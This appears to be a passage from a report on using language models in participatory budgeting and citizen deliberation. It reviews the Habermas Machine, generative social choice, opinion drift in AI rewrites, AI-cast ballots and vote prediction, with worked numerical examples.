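A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method also counts indirect victories, each as strong as the weakest direct victory in its chain. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, which outweighs C's direct victory over A with 5. B beats A through C with a strength of only 5, against 7 for A's direct victory over B. A therefore wins. Adding a near-copy of A wouldn't split its support, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

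The system runs this procedure several times, and the members then rank the winning statements themselves. Their rankings are counted by the same method to choose one statement. Each member privately writes a critique of it, and the system uses the opinions, the critiques and the winning statement to produce revised versions. The members vote again, then say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

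DeepMind trained the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on how participants had ranked statements. Both were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 that is now far behind the best systems.

### What the 2024 study found

The 2023 experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, most of them recruited through an online platform. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as a mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after adjustment for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that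 the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general and not from AI.

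A mediator can also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed it on a line between a sentence accepting the proposal and one rejecting it. If the minority is at 0 and the majority at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave it a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the revised statements gave it 0.36, about a quarter more than its share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. Members preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time, so the change didn't lose the majority's support.

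The measure is rough, since a text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. Despite its extra weight in the text, the minority gained members less often than the majority did, in 20 to 26% of discussions compared with 29 to 32%.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, and on some of them opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit stayed the same.

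When many separate groups shift their views in the same direction, the mediator may be pushing them. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how far the statements leaned towards "agree" and how many people changed their minds in that direction. This is reassuring, but the estimated link was positive, and a study of this size could miss a small one.

Later work has looked at what keeps such systems from reaching more people. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that would do this for them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

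### What would change if money depended on the text

None of the published experiments let the machine decide how to spend money. The participants had little reason to misstate their views, because their pay didn't depend on what the statement said. They could also accept a vague sentence without giving anything up.

Suppose the nine residents, with their budget of 90, all endorse this statement: "We want to improve both districts and give priority to projects with wide support." A treasurer could cite it to fund N1 and N2, which have the most votes, or N1 and S1, which serve both districts. Whoever interprets the statement would therefore make the decision. Requiring the statement to name projects and prices would remove the treasurer's choice, but fewer residents would endorse it because the North and the South could no longer each interpret it in their own way.

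The extra weight for minorities would also be worth money. If a broker divided 90 between two sides according to the weights in the study, a minority of average size would get about 26 under the first statement and 32 under the revised one. That might fairly compensate them for being outnumbered. But once residents knew that complaints about the first draft could earn them money, even those who liked it would have a reason to complain.

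### Several statements instead of one

A group may not have a common view, so generative social choice produces a list of statements, each representing part of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) also proves that this list is fair under certain assumptions. The Habermas Machine's designers don't attempt such a proof.

Their method asks a language model how well a given statement expresses a given person's view, and which of all possible statements would best satisfy a certain number of people in a group. Suppose nine people will get three statements, each meant to represent three of them. The method looks for the statement that some three of the nine would all like as much as possible. It assigns the statement to those three, then repeats the search with the other six.

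The resulting list has a property called balanced justified representation, which means that no three people would all have been satisfied to some level by the same statement when each received one below that level. If there were three such people, all of them would still have been available when the method set aside the first, so it could have chosen the statement they wanted. It must therefore have chosen one that satisfied everyone it set aside at that point to at least that level. But that includes the first of the three, which contradicts the assumption that each received a statement below that level.

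Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, a topic on which a single common statement might contain very little. They collected the views of 100 US residents and reduced them to five statements, then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Of the new sample, 84 considered their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, and only one felt less than "well" represented.

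The proof assumes that the model answers both kinds of question perfectly. It must predict exactly how much each person would like a sentence they've never seen, and find the best sentence anyone could write. The proof also assumes that people state their views honestly.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, account for mistakes by the model. A weaker guarantee still holds if the model misjudges people's satisfaction by a limited amount, or finds a good statement but not the best one. A neglected group then has a valid complaint only if it is somewhat larger than its fair share requires and its preferred statement is better by a wider margin. How much larger the group must be, and how much better the statement, depends on the size of the errors.

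Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a group can claim space in proportion to its size. If nine of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a list that gives each view ten words would be misleading. With a limit of 100 words, the nine are entitled to 90 of them. They compare this to participatory budgeting, with a statement's length corresponding to a project's cost. Their system, PROSE, did better than four simpler methods on existing collections of drug reviews and online comments about improving a city.

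This guarantee would be a useful addition to a funding process, but it wouldn't make the broker neutral. The limit on errors has to cover the person whose views the model predicts worst. If the model predicts northerners well and southerners badly, the stated guarantee becomes weaker for everyone, while the actual errors affect southerners. A fair list of opinions also doesn't settle what to fund, because "fund N2" and "fund S1" can both appear on it even when there is money for only one.

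### Where the result can be steered

The Habermas Machine's designers discuss several of its weaknesses in a later paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025). The paper also appeared as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026).

The model that writes the candidates has agenda power. The designers made sure that no two of the 16 candidates were identical, but did nothing else to make them represent the range of opinion. S1 cannot win if none of them proposes it, however the ballots are counted. A southerner can object in a critique, but the same model then writes the next candidates. A group could reduce this power by letting members add their own statements to the ballot.

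Mistaken predictions can also change which statements people see. In the Schulze example, suppose the model wrongly predicts that one of the four residents who rank A first would rank the statements C, A, B. C now beats A by 6 to 3, B beats C by only 5 to 4, and C wins. The members' own vote limits the damage, but they can't vote for A if the simulated election has eliminated it.

Such errors probably won't affect everyone equally. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training data, and that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. A resident who writes two hesitant sentences also gives the model less information than a neighbour who writes a page. A more powerful general-purpose model doesn't necessarily help. In the 2024 study, the small model trained for this task predicted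 rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model given only instructions. The paper suggests showing people the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

A participant might also exaggerate. Rankings partly limit this, because someone who hates a statement can do no more than put it last. But the models also use what people write. A northerner who would accept N1 and S1 could write that any spending in the South is unacceptable. The second model would then predict that this person ranks the compromise last, and the first might not generate it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the members' vote on the surviving statements, as it does to other voting rules. The designers acknowledge that the machine assumes sincere opinions and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. They call for tests in which people deliberately try to do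 so.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the machine's purpose as well as its possible errors. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine is designed as if a discussion must end in agreement. On this reading, Habermas wanted people to be open to agreement but thought a good debate could end without it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Volpe, who sees a conflict between optimising for consensus and letting people reason freely together.

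Palomo Hernández also objects that participants had no control over the agenda. DeepMind used a language model to generate questions from 175 examples and removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, a group could choose its own questions and use the machine to discuss them.

The Habermas Machine's design has members write and rate texts alone, so nobody has to justify a view to someone who disagrees. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that such a process isn't deliberation at all. Sætra notes that the study measured agreement with statements but not whether members came to trust or respect each other.

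The designers reply that privacy may help people say what they really think, because no one in the group can judge them for it. In surveys, participants reported learning about other views and almost never feeling pressure to adopt one. The designers concede that the method loses some of the trust and empathy people can build face to face, and they call it an open question whether a good proposal requires these. This can't be answered from the 2024 study because the groups without a mediator only read each other's opinions, so nobody has compared the machine with five people talking to each other.

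The reply to the objection about agreement is that "common ground" can include a clear account of a dispute. A statement might record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and leave the disagreement to a vote or a negotiation. The designers also describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can reject. This answers part of the objection, but in the experiments members chose between two statements at the end and could reject both only by giving them low ratings. A "none of these" option would bring the procedure closer to the designers' description.

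The more modest use seems better for a shared budget. The nine residents need a decision, which they can reach without pretending that they all want the same thing. A text that explains why the North wants N2 and the South wants S1 could help them before a vote, and the counting rule would still determine who gets the money.

Sætra is also concerned that people may examine a text less critically if they believe a machine wrote it without bias. In the 2024 study, outside readers thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion. The readers may have been right, since the mediators had opinions on the same questions, but a text that looks impartial can still favor one side.

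### Models change opinions when they rewrite them

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models preserve people's opinions when editing their writing. Nine models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and GPT, either improved social media posts or turned short arguments into posts, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The posts and arguments covered 13 disputed topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms.

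Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers that compared it with texts whose position was known. They took equal numbers of posts from each side and measured the average change in score. If a model only made every post more forceful, supporters' scores would rise, opponents' scores would fall, and these changes would largely cancel out. They also excluded rewrites that switched sides, because a writer would probably notice those.

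The scores still moved in consistent directions. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, shifted posts towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion and most other topics, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although a few shifts weren't statistically significant. A town therefore couldn't rely on a second model to correct the first one's slant.

Asking a model for its opinion isn't a reliable test either. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, they expressed a favourable view but edited posts the other way.

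The main limitation is that software scored the texts. Human readers might not notice some of the shifts, or might not be persuaded by them. But similar shifts could occur when a broker polishes residents' proposals. If its model makes proposals for cycle lanes sound slightly more appealing and proposals for parking slightly less, each edit could still look like a harmless improvement in style.

### How a small shift can grow

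The study also includes a mathematical model of what happens when people keep reading each other's edited posts. It extends a standard model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. In each round, a person's new opinion is a mixture of their original opinion and the average opinion they see from others:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen from others

Here λ is the person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Without AI, people see each other's actual opinions, but with AI they see an opinion x as f(x) = mx + b.

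Suppose everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2 and an original opinion of 0.5, and the AI changes each opinion x to 0.9x + 0.1. An opinion of 0.5 becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, so one pass moves it by 0.05. People then respond to the edited posts and write new ones, which the AI also edits.

| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion others see after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.586 |
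| 2 | 0.569 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.631 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.674 |
| Equilibrium | 0.643 | 0.679 |

At equilibrium, opinions stay the same from one round to the next, so x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1). This simplifies to x = 0.18 + 0.72x, which gives x = 0.18 / 0.28, or about 0.64. Opinion has moved by 0.14, nearly three times the effect of a single edit.

More generally, if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the one-pass shift multiplied by

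(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example this is 0.8 / 0.28, or 2.86. With a stubbornness of 0.5, it would be only 0.91, and opinion would settle at about 0.545. The edits therefore accumulate only if people are fairly open to influence.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They simulated the users' opinions and responses to each other, and based the AI's edits on Gemma's measured behaviour. When 60% of users adopted the AI editor, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average shift from one editing pass.

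### One sentence in the instructions

An operator can also create a slant by changing a model's instructions. The social network X's "Explain this post" feature uses the language model Grok to add context to posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from X's published instructions and tried it on 78 posts about abortion, half from each side.

When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of the statements supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. Without the guideline that asked for "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

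There is no evidence that X wrote the guideline to affect the abortion debate, and the test used only 78 old posts on one topic. The result still matters for funding processes because it shows that one general sentence in the instructions can favour a side without mentioning it. Outsiders could trace the cause only because X had published the instructions. A town that uses AI to describe projects could also publish its instructions, and could test the effect of each sentence by removing it.

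### From opinions to votes

In an ordinary participatory budgeting vote, residents usually read a description and then vote. The slant affects them only once, so the relevant figure is closer to 0.05, and 0.64 doesn't apply. The larger effect requires people to keep responding to each other through the same AI. That could happen in a long online discussion, in repeated rounds of statements and critiques, or over several years if each round's proposals draw on the last.

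The effect on votes also depends on how many people are undecided. Suppose 1,000 residents each approve a playground if their opinion of it is above 0.5, and a slanted description raises every opinion by 0.05. The playground gains 50 votes if opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but none if half are at 0.2 and half at 0.8.

A slant is dangerous if it helps one kind of project, or the projects of people who write in a certain way, because a slant that helps every project equally may not change the ranking. Nobody has shown that language models favour particular kinds of local project as consistently as they shift posts about abortion or gun control. A city could test for this before a vote by having its model rewrite past proposals and asking residents to rate the original and edited versions.

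### AI summaries in public consultations

*Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of a 2026 OECD report produced with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examines 50 cases of AI use in citizen participation from 22 countries. It describes nine uses, including translation, moderation and "sense-making" (grouping and summarising large numbers of comments). Sense-making, chatbots and translation are among the most widespread, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026). The cases came from desk research, and the OECD warns against generalising from them.

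The report also lists the Habermas Machine among tools for facilitating discussion. The virtual assembly had 200 members, not 5,734 as the report says, which is the number of participants across all the experiments.

The main argument for AI summaries is that they help organisers handle large numbers of comments. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, received 1.9 million submissions through its website, and the organisers used AI to analyse and group them. In 2024, Cambridge, in England, used a tool from Go Vocal to analyse comments on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods. The council's consultation team estimated that the tool cut the analysis time by about half. Staff could use the time saved to read difficult comments more carefully or to reach people who hadn't responded.

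The published account of the Cambridge case gives no error rate, and the time saved doesn't show whether the summary was accurate. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier research that found political bias when language models summarised a range of opinions. In a 2021 experiment on Madrid's participation website, AI tools reduced information overload for users, but the summaries of comments still needed improvement.

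A summary also has to leave things out. If 2% of the submissions to the Grand Débat, or 38,000 contributions, had made the same request, a list of the ten most common themes might still not have mentioned it. In participatory budgeting, a request left out of the summary may never become a project that people can vote for. Officials can check for such omissions by reading a random sample of submissions and looking for their requests in the summary. In a sample of 400, they would expect to find about eight submissions that made a request as common as this one.

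## Language models that cast or predict residents' ballots

Besides summarising residents' comments, a language model could take over part of the voting. Researchers have tested models that choose projects themselves, fill in a particular resident's ballot, or predict which proposals will win. The models were often wrong about individuals but did better on totals. Totals are reliable only if the errors on different ballots offset each other, and errors from the same model may not.

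### Choosing the projects directly

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave three open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen2.5) the data from 24 small participatory budgeting votes. Each vote had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The models had to choose projects with as many total approvals as possible without exceeding the budget. The benchmark was a greedy rule that ranks projects by votes per unit of cost.

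Damle and Faltings also tested whether the models needed ballots. In one version they had GPT-4o rewrite the ballots as ordinary text. In another they removed the votes and left only the voters' age, sex and education.

| What the models received | Approvals, as a share of the benchmark | Answers in the right format and within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 67% | 80% |
| Ballots rewritten as text | 70% | 75% |
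| Voters' age, sex and education only | 68% | 72% |

Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can infer what a community wants. But the figures could also mean that the models made poor use of the ballots. A program that funds the cheapest projects would also collect many approvals, without any information about residents. Real votes did help the strongest model, Qwen, whose best score was 90% with ballots and 82% without them.

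Some of the mistakes were elementary. In one answer, Llama wrote that its five chosen projects cost $815,825 and that it would keep only three to stay within $500,000, then listed all five. In another, it stopped after spending $137,000. These models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at arithmetic. Still, a greedy count takes a few lines of code and gives the same answer every time, so there is little reason to use a language model for it. The benchmark also builds in a particular definition of fairness. For the nine residents, its correct answer is to fund N1 and N2, so a model with a perfect score would leave the South with nothing.

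### Filling in a resident's ballot

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. In an online experiment, 180 university students in Zurich voted on which of 24 possible city projects to fund with 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers then ran LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 Turbo 180 times each on the same task. In some runs the model also received a short profile of one student, based on that student's survey answers about districts and types of project. The table converts the paper's similarity scores into approximate numbers for ballots with five choices.

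| Who filled in the ballot | Choices in common with the student, out of 5 | Pairs of projects in the same order as in the students' overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.0 | 50% |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.2 | 48% |
| LLaMA-2 with profile | 1.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 70% |
| GPT-4 with profile | 2.3 | 77% |

Even when given a student's profile, GPT-4 predicted fewer than half of that student's choices correctly, though its overall ranking was much closer to the real one. Without profiles, it strongly favoured transport, especially bicycle projects. Profiles reduced that bias, but they also led GPT-4 to give too many votes to a student's own district or favourite type of project. The students themselves typically gave these nearly half of their votes. Ballots like GPT-4's would make residents look more self-interested than they are. For example, the software might leave S1 off the ballot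 of a northerner who also likes it.

When Yang and colleagues reversed the list of projects, LLaMA-2's overall ranking changed substantially. Each ballot still came with a convincing explanation, so reading individual ballots wouldn't reveal problems like this.

Political choices between two options are easier to predict. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes augmented democracy as a form of participation that falls between electing representatives and voting on everything directly, in which software agents do some of the work.

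The researchers trained six models on half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time and several others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a simple rule that assumes people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. For example, among left-wing participants choosing a policy from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time.

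All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree, even after training on equal numbers from each group. If a city used such models to cast ballots, everyone would still have one vote, but the votes cast for liberals and graduates would be more likely to match what they wanted.

### What makes a good digital representative?

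*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a representative, which might not need to copy a person exactly, by the group's decision. By this definition, a representative is as good as the person if the decision is, on average, worth just as much to the participants when the representative takes part in the person's place.

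One test used data from the Habermas Machine experiments, with language models writing critiques of the draft statements in the participants' place. When trained models replaced the whole group's critiques, the participants' estimated agreement with the revised text fell little or not at all, but it dropped clearly with untrained models. These estimates came from another AI model, not from the participants.

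The outcome test is easy to pass in a large vote because one ballot among 10,000 almost never changes the result. A representative that approved playgrounds no matter whose ballot it cast would look harmless if a city tested it on one resident at a time. The city would have to replace thousands of ballots at once to see the damage. Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives to simulate decisions in advance and don't recommend using them in place of people.

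### Do wrong ballots change the winners?

In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) studied both the ballots and the count. They gave survey answers from voters in Aarau's participatory budget and three US national elections to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, then compared the AI ballots with the real ones. Consistency, a measure based on how often the AI and real ballots agreed in comparisons between pairs of options, averaged 82% in the US elections, which had two options, 27% on a trial ballot with five projects, and 5% on Aarau's real ballot with 33 projects.

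The winning projects were much more consistent than the ballots. Under equal shares and another proportional method, Phragmén's rule, consistency averaged 69%, 30.7% higher than under the greedy rule. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because equal shares funds more projects and so has more chances to match. With the number of winners held equal, the gap fell to 21.4%.

Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When they removed 80% of Aarau's voters, equal shares still selected 84% of the same winners. This is a good reason to prefer equal shares if some ballots are unreliable, but it protects the result only on average.

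Suppose the nine residents use equal shares, and an AI system wrongly adds N2, a northern project, to one southerner's ballot. N2 now has six supporters and costs each of them 7.50, so the rule funds it first. That southerner has 2.50 left and the other three have 10 each. Their total of 32.50 is too little to fund S1, which costs 40. If the city then spends the leftover money by the greedy rule, it funds N1 and the South gets nothing. If it instead raises everyone's virtual budget to just under 12, the South can afford S1.

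### Errors that don't cancel

A single model that casts or predicts residents' ballots can bias thousands of them in the same direction within one vote, just as a model shared by a hundred towns can bias their shortlists in the same direction.

Suppose 10,000 residents vote on a cycle lane and a playground, and there is money for only one. In truth, 5,100 approve the cycle lane and 5,000 approve the playground. An AI system fills in 3,000 of the ballots. It gets those residents' views of the cycle lane right but overstates their approval of the playground by five percentage points, marking 1,650 of them as approving when only 1,500 do. The playground gets 5,150 votes and wins by 50.

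If the system instead favors neither answer but gets each resident's view of the playground wrong one time in five, it will wrongly add about 300 approvals and wrongly leave out about 300, so the total hardly changes. The typical net error is √(3,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 22 votes, far too few to overturn a lead of 100.

| Type of error | AI ballots that are right about the playground | Wrong ballots | Effect on the playground's total |
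|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point tilt | 95% | 150 | 150 extra votes |
| Unrelated errors | 80% | about 600 | typically about 22 votes, up or down |

The wrong project wins under the more accurate system. In a city ten times as large, the bias would add 1,500 votes, while random errors would typically add or remove about 69. A supplier that advertises 95% accuracy has therefore left out the figure a city most needs, which is how much the errors favour each kind of project.

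Using several models helps only if they lean in different directions. If five models each fill in a fifth of the AI ballots, the typical combined tilt is 45% of a single model's when their tilts are uncorrelated, but 92% when the correlation is 0.8.

There are signs that models share tilts. Gudiño and colleagues found that the majority prediction of their models was no better than single models' predictions. That would be surprising if the models' errors were unrelated, although weaker models can also drag down a majority. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises research in which language models fell back on progressive positions when they were no longer instructed to play a particular person. In one study it cites, debates among AI agents drifted to the left even when the agents had opposing identities. Nine models also mostly leaned the same way when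 they rewrote people's social media posts. None of this establishes a shared tilt on benches or cycle lanes, which a city would have to measure for itself.

### The case for AI ballots

Ordinary votes can be unrepresentative too, because few people take part. In 2024, 7,260 voters in Toulouse decided how to divide €8 million among projects, or about €1,100 per voter. If residents who don't vote want different things from those who do, counting only the voters also biases the result.

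Suppose 70% of residents vote and half of them approve a playground, while only 42% of non-voters would approve it. Support among all residents is then 47.6%. Counting only the voters gives 50%, an error of 2.4 points. Adding AI ballots that overstate non-voters' approval by five points gives 49.1%, an error of 1.5 points. In general, AI ballots make the total more accurate if they misstate non-voters' approval by less than the difference between voters and non-voters. If that difference were only three points, AI ballots with the same five-point error would make the total less accurate.

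Majumdar and colleagues found some support for using AI ballots to represent non-voters. They identified Aarau voters who resembled typical non-voters, for example in having little interest in politics, and removed their ballots. Under equal shares, AI ballots for 94 of 126 such people restored up to 50% more of the lost consistency than AI ballots for randomly chosen voters. But these people had all voted and answered detailed surveys about the projects they liked, and removing those answers from the models' instructions caused the largest drop in accuracy. Real non-voters rarely leave such a record, so AI ballots for them would depend more on assumptions about people like them.

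A city could survey a random sample of non-voters to find out what they want, which would also reveal any tilt in AI-cast ballots. If an AI system makes unrelated errors on a fifth of ballots, a five-point tilt is about twice the sampling error in a survey of 320 people. But with the survey in hand, the city may not need AI ballots, and could instead use a model to get more from a small sample, as Gudiño and colleagues did. In their study, the choices of about 13 people explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267 participants. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised this to about 75%. When the sample included a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

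Buterin's proposal of February 2026 instead addresses limited attention. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he sees this as the main problem for online organisations, whose members may face thousands of proposals on subjects they don't know. Members usually delegate their votes, which leaves a small group of delegates with most of the power. Buterin would give each person a "personal governance agent", a private language model trained on that person's writing, among other things.

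Personal agents have a clear advantage over AI ballots for non-voters, because people choose to use an agent and can correct it. An agent given someone's writing should also make fewer mistakes than one given only their age and education. But a million personal agents could all run on the same model. Power would then move from a few well-known delegates to one supplier, and members would find it harder to notice how its model leaned.

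### Some agents get more for their users

The ballot experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested much newer models and had AI agents negotiate on people's behalf instead of filling in ballots. The researchers first let the agents write policy statements, but the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. They then made the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

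They ran 5,947 of these discussions with simulated people and measured how close each final budget came to what a person had wanted. Suppose someone wants to split the money among four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, but each gets 25 percent. The gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. The score is 100 minus half that sum, or 80.

People got closer to their preferred budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific figures. Exaggerating the figures worked less well than stating them honestly, but better than giving none. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those that ran on four other models, and those that ran on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference.

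These negotiations fail formal anonymity, which requires treating people interchangeably, because two people with identical wishes can get different results if one has a better model or knows how to instruct it. A city could give everyone the same model and limit the length of messages, but residents would still write different instructions. Ballots avoid this problem at the counting stage because a vote counts the same however well the voter argues.

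Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI system that made the decision. Most preferred to take part themselves, and they preferred sending an agent to relying on the single system. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

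### The case against

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, even if they become accurate. They think voting does more than transmit wishes, though they accept that elected politicians often represent people badly and that an AI agent might follow its user's wishes more faithfully.

One objection is that people develop as citizens by taking part, and that they can't do this through software. Another is that an agent trained on someone's past answers treats that person's views as fixed, while people who meet their opponents sometimes change their minds. These are strong objections to replacing Porto Alegre's assemblies, where delegates spent months comparing each other's streets. They are weaker against an agent that helps someone get through a list of 200 projects on a phone, because voting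 that way involves little discussion anyway.

Lazar and Manuali also ask why the losing side should accept the result. After an ordinary vote, the losers can see that more people wanted something else. With AI ballots, they can still check the count, but they can't tell whether the ballots express anyone's wishes. This problem is serious if the city casts ballots for people who never asked it to, but much smaller if the software only drafts ballots and the city counts them after residents approve them.

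Having residents approve AI-drafted ballots is an imperfect check, since Deep Funding's maintainers typically changed only a few of the 70 or so weights an AI system had filled in for them. It would also bring in fewer non-voters than automatic voting, because people would still have to open the draft. Even so, low turnout is easier to see and discuss than a bias in thousands of automatic ballots, which could go unnoticed for years.

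Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents would think as differently from each other as the people they represent do. Such differences are one reason large groups can make good decisions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, students who could choose freely approved anywhere from 2 to all 24 projects, with a median of 10, while GPT-4's ballots clustered around 5. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, increased the variety but moved its ballots slightly further from the students' overall result.

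### Predicting which proposals will win

Predicting the winners doesn't require a ballot for every resident. In *Privacy-Aware Predictions in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) used proposals and past vote totals, without any information about individual voters. They used the results of a 2022 vote in Toulouse and a 2016 vote in Wrocław to try to predict each city's next vote. They compared GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 with standard statistical models and random guesses.

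The language models did badly without past results. Llama sorted Toulouse's projects into a few classes and predicted the same number of votes for every project in a class, and its numbers were far from the real ones. Llama and GPT-4 both improved greatly when they also received similar projects from the earlier vote. GPT-4 then put about 68% of pairs of Toulouse projects in the right order, and Llama about 76% of pairs in Wrocław. The best statistical models ordered about 68% of pairs correctly in Toulouse and 72% in Wrocław. The best one in Toulouse was a simple model that gives weights to the words in a proposal. A city could publish those weights, so it would give up very little accuracy by choosing a method that outsiders can check.

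A model can get most pairs right and still predict the wrong winners. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winners predicted by that version of Llama overlapped with Wrocław's real winners by 0.10, barely above the 0.08 for random guesses.

Zambrano and colleagues would leave the final selection to people. But organisers would be tempted to drop proposals predicted to do poorly, since checking the cost and feasibility of each one takes staff time. In Toulouse, the best language-model prediction of the top 30% of projects had an overlap of about 0.35 with the real top 30%. Such a list would leave out about 27 of the 55 most popular projects, and residents would never learn that these could have won.

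The filter would also seem more accurate than it is. A proposal kept off the ballot receives no votes, so nobody can find out if the prediction was wrong, and the next model will learn only from the proposals that got through. Zambrano and colleagues note that the model would score repeats of past winners highly, and that proposers might copy the language of successful projects. In Toulouse, GPT-4 also seemed to favour expensive projects. A new kind of project from a district that has never won anything would be at a disadvantage on all these counts.

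Shortlisting projects by predicted votes could be unfair even if the predictions are correct. Suppose the city of nine residents has room for two projects on its ballot and correctly predicts five votes each for N1 and N2 and four for S1. It shortlists the two northern projects. Equal shares would have funded S1, but no counting rule can fund a project that isn't on the ballot. The city can avoid this by using predictions only to decide the order in which staff check proposals, and by putting every feasible proposal to the vote. If the ballot has to be short, the city can reserve places for each district.

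## AI systems given charge of awards: Albania's procurement minister and Polygon's grant allocator

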